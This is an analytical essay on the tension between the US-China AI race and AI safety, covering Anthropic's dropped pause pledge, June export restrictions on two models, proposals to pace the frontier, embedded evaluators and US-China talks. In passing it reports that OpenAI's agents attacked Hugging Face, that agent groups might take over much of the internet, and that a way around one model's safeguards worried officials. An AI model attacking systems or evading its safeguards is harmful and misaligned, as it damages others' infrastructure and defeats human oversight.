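Arms control offers precedents for agreements narrower than a treaty on superintelligence. One is the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963 so that their leaders could reach each other in a crisis. It required no inspectors or agreed count of weapons, and both countries kept building missiles after they installed it. Trump and Xi have agreed to open a closely comparable channel for reporting AI incidents.

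## Warning of danger while racing

Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up their direct line, so rivals can compete and take precautions at the same time. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project argued in August 2026 that the safety and race framings of AI are harder to combine. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down and cooperate with every country that could build it, while fear of losing to China is a reason to speed up and shut China out. His main example is Anthropic. He finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance" than the company's, because it supports worldwide restraint but wants to deny advanced chips to China, whose cooperation it would need.

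A person can want every country to develop AI more slowly and still want the United States to stay ahead, though the two aims conflict in practice. The best reply to Mueller is that racing now would build a lead that allows more caution later. A developer with a rival close behind feels pressure to release each model as soon as it works, whereas one far ahead can stop to fix problems.

### What a lead can buy

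In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but current models misbehave in ways that people can study.

To stay ahead while pausing, American developers need a lead longer than the pause. Most estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, although Trump claimed in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the lead is six months and American developers stop for a year while Chinese ones continue, the United States ends up six months behind.

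Slowing down would give American developers no more extra time than stopping. At three-quarters speed, they would lose a quarter of a month of their lead every month. Their six-month lead would be gone after two years, and they would have gained six months in total. As Kumari notes, Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

One way to get more time is to slow the rival as well. If a shortage of chips also held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, the American lead would not shrink. This reasoning reconciles the chip controls Amodei supports with his call for caution, which answers Mueller's charge of incoherence. But the controls also give China less reason to cooperate and more reason to make its own chips.

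The leader must also be willing to use its lead for caution, and gaining that lead can leave less time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If the effort to get ahead brought dangerous models eight months closer and the lead then allowed a six-month delay, the world would have two months less to prepare than if nobody had tried to get ahead.

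A delay longer than the lead would require the rival to slow down too, and a way to verify that it had. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the missile limits of the 1970s. The columnist objects that satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

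### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

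This follows the logic that a lead buys time, but it also shows a weakness in it. If two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither has to pause. The rule would require restraint only when one company was well ahead and under little pressure to hurry. Even if China were years behind, OpenAI could be close enough for Anthropic to keep going without a pause.

In later essays, Amodei explains why he would not stop alone. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on having a lead, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

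He also wants Anthropic to compete so that it can start what he calls a "race to the top", in which its safety practices spread to competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He thinks the approach works best when Anthropic is in the lead.

If so, dropping a safety promise could spread too, since other companies can point out that even Anthropic no longer makes it. A defender could answer that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful competitor takes its place, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one the company would break. Both points are reasonable, but they are arguments for rules that bind every developer.

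Even without such rules, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is some evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, but weaker evidence that it would give up its technical lead, because a company can keep training models while it delays a release.

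### The June order and the ban on two models

The government tried to address both the dangers of AI and the race with China that summer. Trump postponed an executive order on frontier models in May, citing competition with China, and signed it on June 2. In the order, he credited American success to the absence of burdensome regulation, but he also asked companies to let security officials examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. He specified that this did not authorise compulsory licensing.

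Critics quoted by the Internet Governance Project called the scheme voluntary in name only, because no large company could risk ignoring it. They also objected that the government's tests would be secret and that companies could not appeal.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Mueller says the department did exactly what the order had ruled out, but the order ruled this out only for its own review scheme, and export controls are a separate power.

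According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the flaw narrow and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same ability. An export control was an odd remedy for a safety flaw, because it left Americans legally free to exploit the flaw while barring Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restriction makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from rivals. The race framing can therefore lead to heavy regulation of American companies, although its supporters usually use it to argue against regulation.

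Jon Decker, who heads the advocacy group American Commitment, blamed Anthropic for this. In the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), he cited an unnamed official's remark to Politico that a company cannot tell everyone its product might destroy the world and expect the government to stay away. Decker also complained that the government had since restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so Anthropic's warnings were now hurting its competitors too.

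He accused Amodei of wanting rules for others but not for himself. The day before the restrictions, Amodei had asked for the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he had proposed that qualified third parties first test them for specified dangers. Supporting that process is consistent with objecting to a sudden order over a disputed flaw.

### A reading from Fudan

Three days after the restrictions began, Yao Xu and Guo Borui examined Anthropic's motives in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Fudan University paper published in Shanghai. They see Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as both a set of policy proposals and a way to serve Anthropic's commercial and political interests.

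The commercial part of their argument matches the American charge that compulsory testing would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. They add that Anthropic was preparing to go public, so investors might pay for its reputation for safety.

Yao and Guo's political argument is less familiar in American criticism. They think Anthropic was trying to repair its relations with the Trump administration by adopting its goals. They point out that Amodei proposed banning fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, and argue that if he were concerned with the safety of all humanity, the ban would cover foreign wars too. They explain his proposed alliance of democracies and his support for chip controls in the same way.

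Amodei's record casts some doubt on this. In 2024, when Biden was president, he had already called for an alliance of democracies with military superiority. He may have repeated the idea in June partly because it suited Trump, but he didn't adopt it for that reason. His willingness to let democracies use autonomous weapons abroad is also consistent with his long-held view that democracies need to be stronger than their rivals.

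Yao and Guo infer motives from whose interests a proposal serves, and they cite no private statements by Anthropic. They also write from a university in the country whose access to chips Anthropic wants to cut. Their most useful evidence, that Anthropic went 18 days without its two models, goes partly against their theory that the company was seeking the government's favour. They conclude that a company which ties itself to national strategy can suffer when the state expands its controls, and this is better supported than their account of what Amodei wanted.

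### Two calls to pace the frontier

On July 26, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,324 signatories warned that AI could soon develop faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments and companies could later decide whether to use these tools to slow down. Mueller treats the letter as Anthropic's own position, though he describes the signatories as employees.

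Amodei adopted the phrase for his September 12 essay. He said he had become more cautious because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access much like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because competition law may forbid such agreements. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of cooperation with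 China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei also repeated Anthropic's requests for action on chips, smuggling and distillation. He wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He told CBS in an interview that he had "a hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) took this as a call for an AI cold war.

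The New Indian Express tests the essay against the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leading state may pause while the state behind it sprints to overtake. It says the model's solution is for the trailing state to become more afraid of catastrophe, and that losing access to chips would not make it more afraid. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on accidents with Beijing. The United States would give up little by sharing that information, and doing so might give Chinese officials their own reasons to slow down.

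Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But if AI becomes powerful enough for a small lead to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, he asks, why assume that the United States will still control it? This objection is stronger than Mueller's because it applies even if China never cooperates. Amodei's answer must be that researchers would make the systems controllable given enough time, so the value of the lead depends on safety research succeeding before the lead runs out.

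### Replies from the industry and governments

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support, and that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. That looks like the race to the top that Amodei describes, although OpenAI also had to restore confidence after the Hugging Face attack. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

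Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies with the economist George Stigler's theory that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The theory would explain why companies ask for rules, but it also implies they do not expect those rules to ruin them.

The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese open models. Beijing has an obvious interest in discrediting chip controls, but its reaction supports the practical part of Mueller's argument, because Chinese commentators saw an attempt at containment in a request for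 restraint that came with new restrictions.

### The talks with China

Trump and Xi still agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would produce a "protocol", particularly to keep AI models from non-state actors.

China's commerce ministry later said that a first session was held in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When the leaders met in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold the "next round" in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share its technology while it was ahead.

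It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but AsiaOne reports no separate session and no published text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", but did not specify them.

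The clearest result, as Bessent described it on television, is that people should stay involved in military decisions. In one version he applied the rule to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other only to major operations. A published text would have to specify which version the leaders meant. Even the narrower one would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

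The new American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures but did not call off the meeting. Neither government has accepted a limit on developing more capable models, so the talks are not evidence that a country can race and also agree to slow down.

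### Which motives fit

Companies' own choices are better evidence of why they warn of danger than the government's actions, which reveal little about companies' motives. Most of those choices, however, have more than one plausible explanation.

| Choice | How self-interest could explain it | How sincere concern could explain it | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | It keeps up with competitors | A less careful company might take its place | Both, but self-interest more easily |
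| Anthropic disputes the June restrictions | It protects its sales and reputation | The order rested on a flaw that other models shared | Both |
| Employees sign the July letter | They may enjoy the attention, but a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares | They fear losing control of what they build | Mainly concern |
| Anthropic invites embedded evaluators | It reassures investors before a share sale | Outsiders can catch mistakes and broken promises | Both |
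| Amodei proposes a joint slowdown | The leading companies keep their positions and spend less on outdoing each other | A company that slows alone may achieve little | Both |
| Amodei asks for stricter limits on China | Cheap competitors lose chips and access to American models | A longer lead leaves more time for caution | Both |
| OpenAI matches the evaluator pledge | It repairs its reputation after an attack by its own agents | The attack showed that it needed outside checks | Both |
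| Zuckerberg rejects a joint slowdown | Meta stays free to set its own pace | He thinks each company can delay unsafe models itself | Both |

Whether a company is sincere is a separate question from whether its position is consistent. Amodei could be entirely sincere and still have a plan that fails because the lead is too short, and a cynical company could propose a plan that works.

To separate the motives, an observer would need to see a company make a choice that seriously hurt its business while its American competitors carried on. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos comes closest, but releasing the model could also have hurt the company's business if hackers had used it.

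Amodei's November outline for legislation could provide a better test. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would most restrict the company that had automated the most research, and Anthropic reports that AI already does about a quarter of its research work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. If it kept to a strict speed limit before the law required one, while OpenAI did not, self-interest would be a much less convincing explanation. The embedded evaluators could report whether it had kept to the limit.
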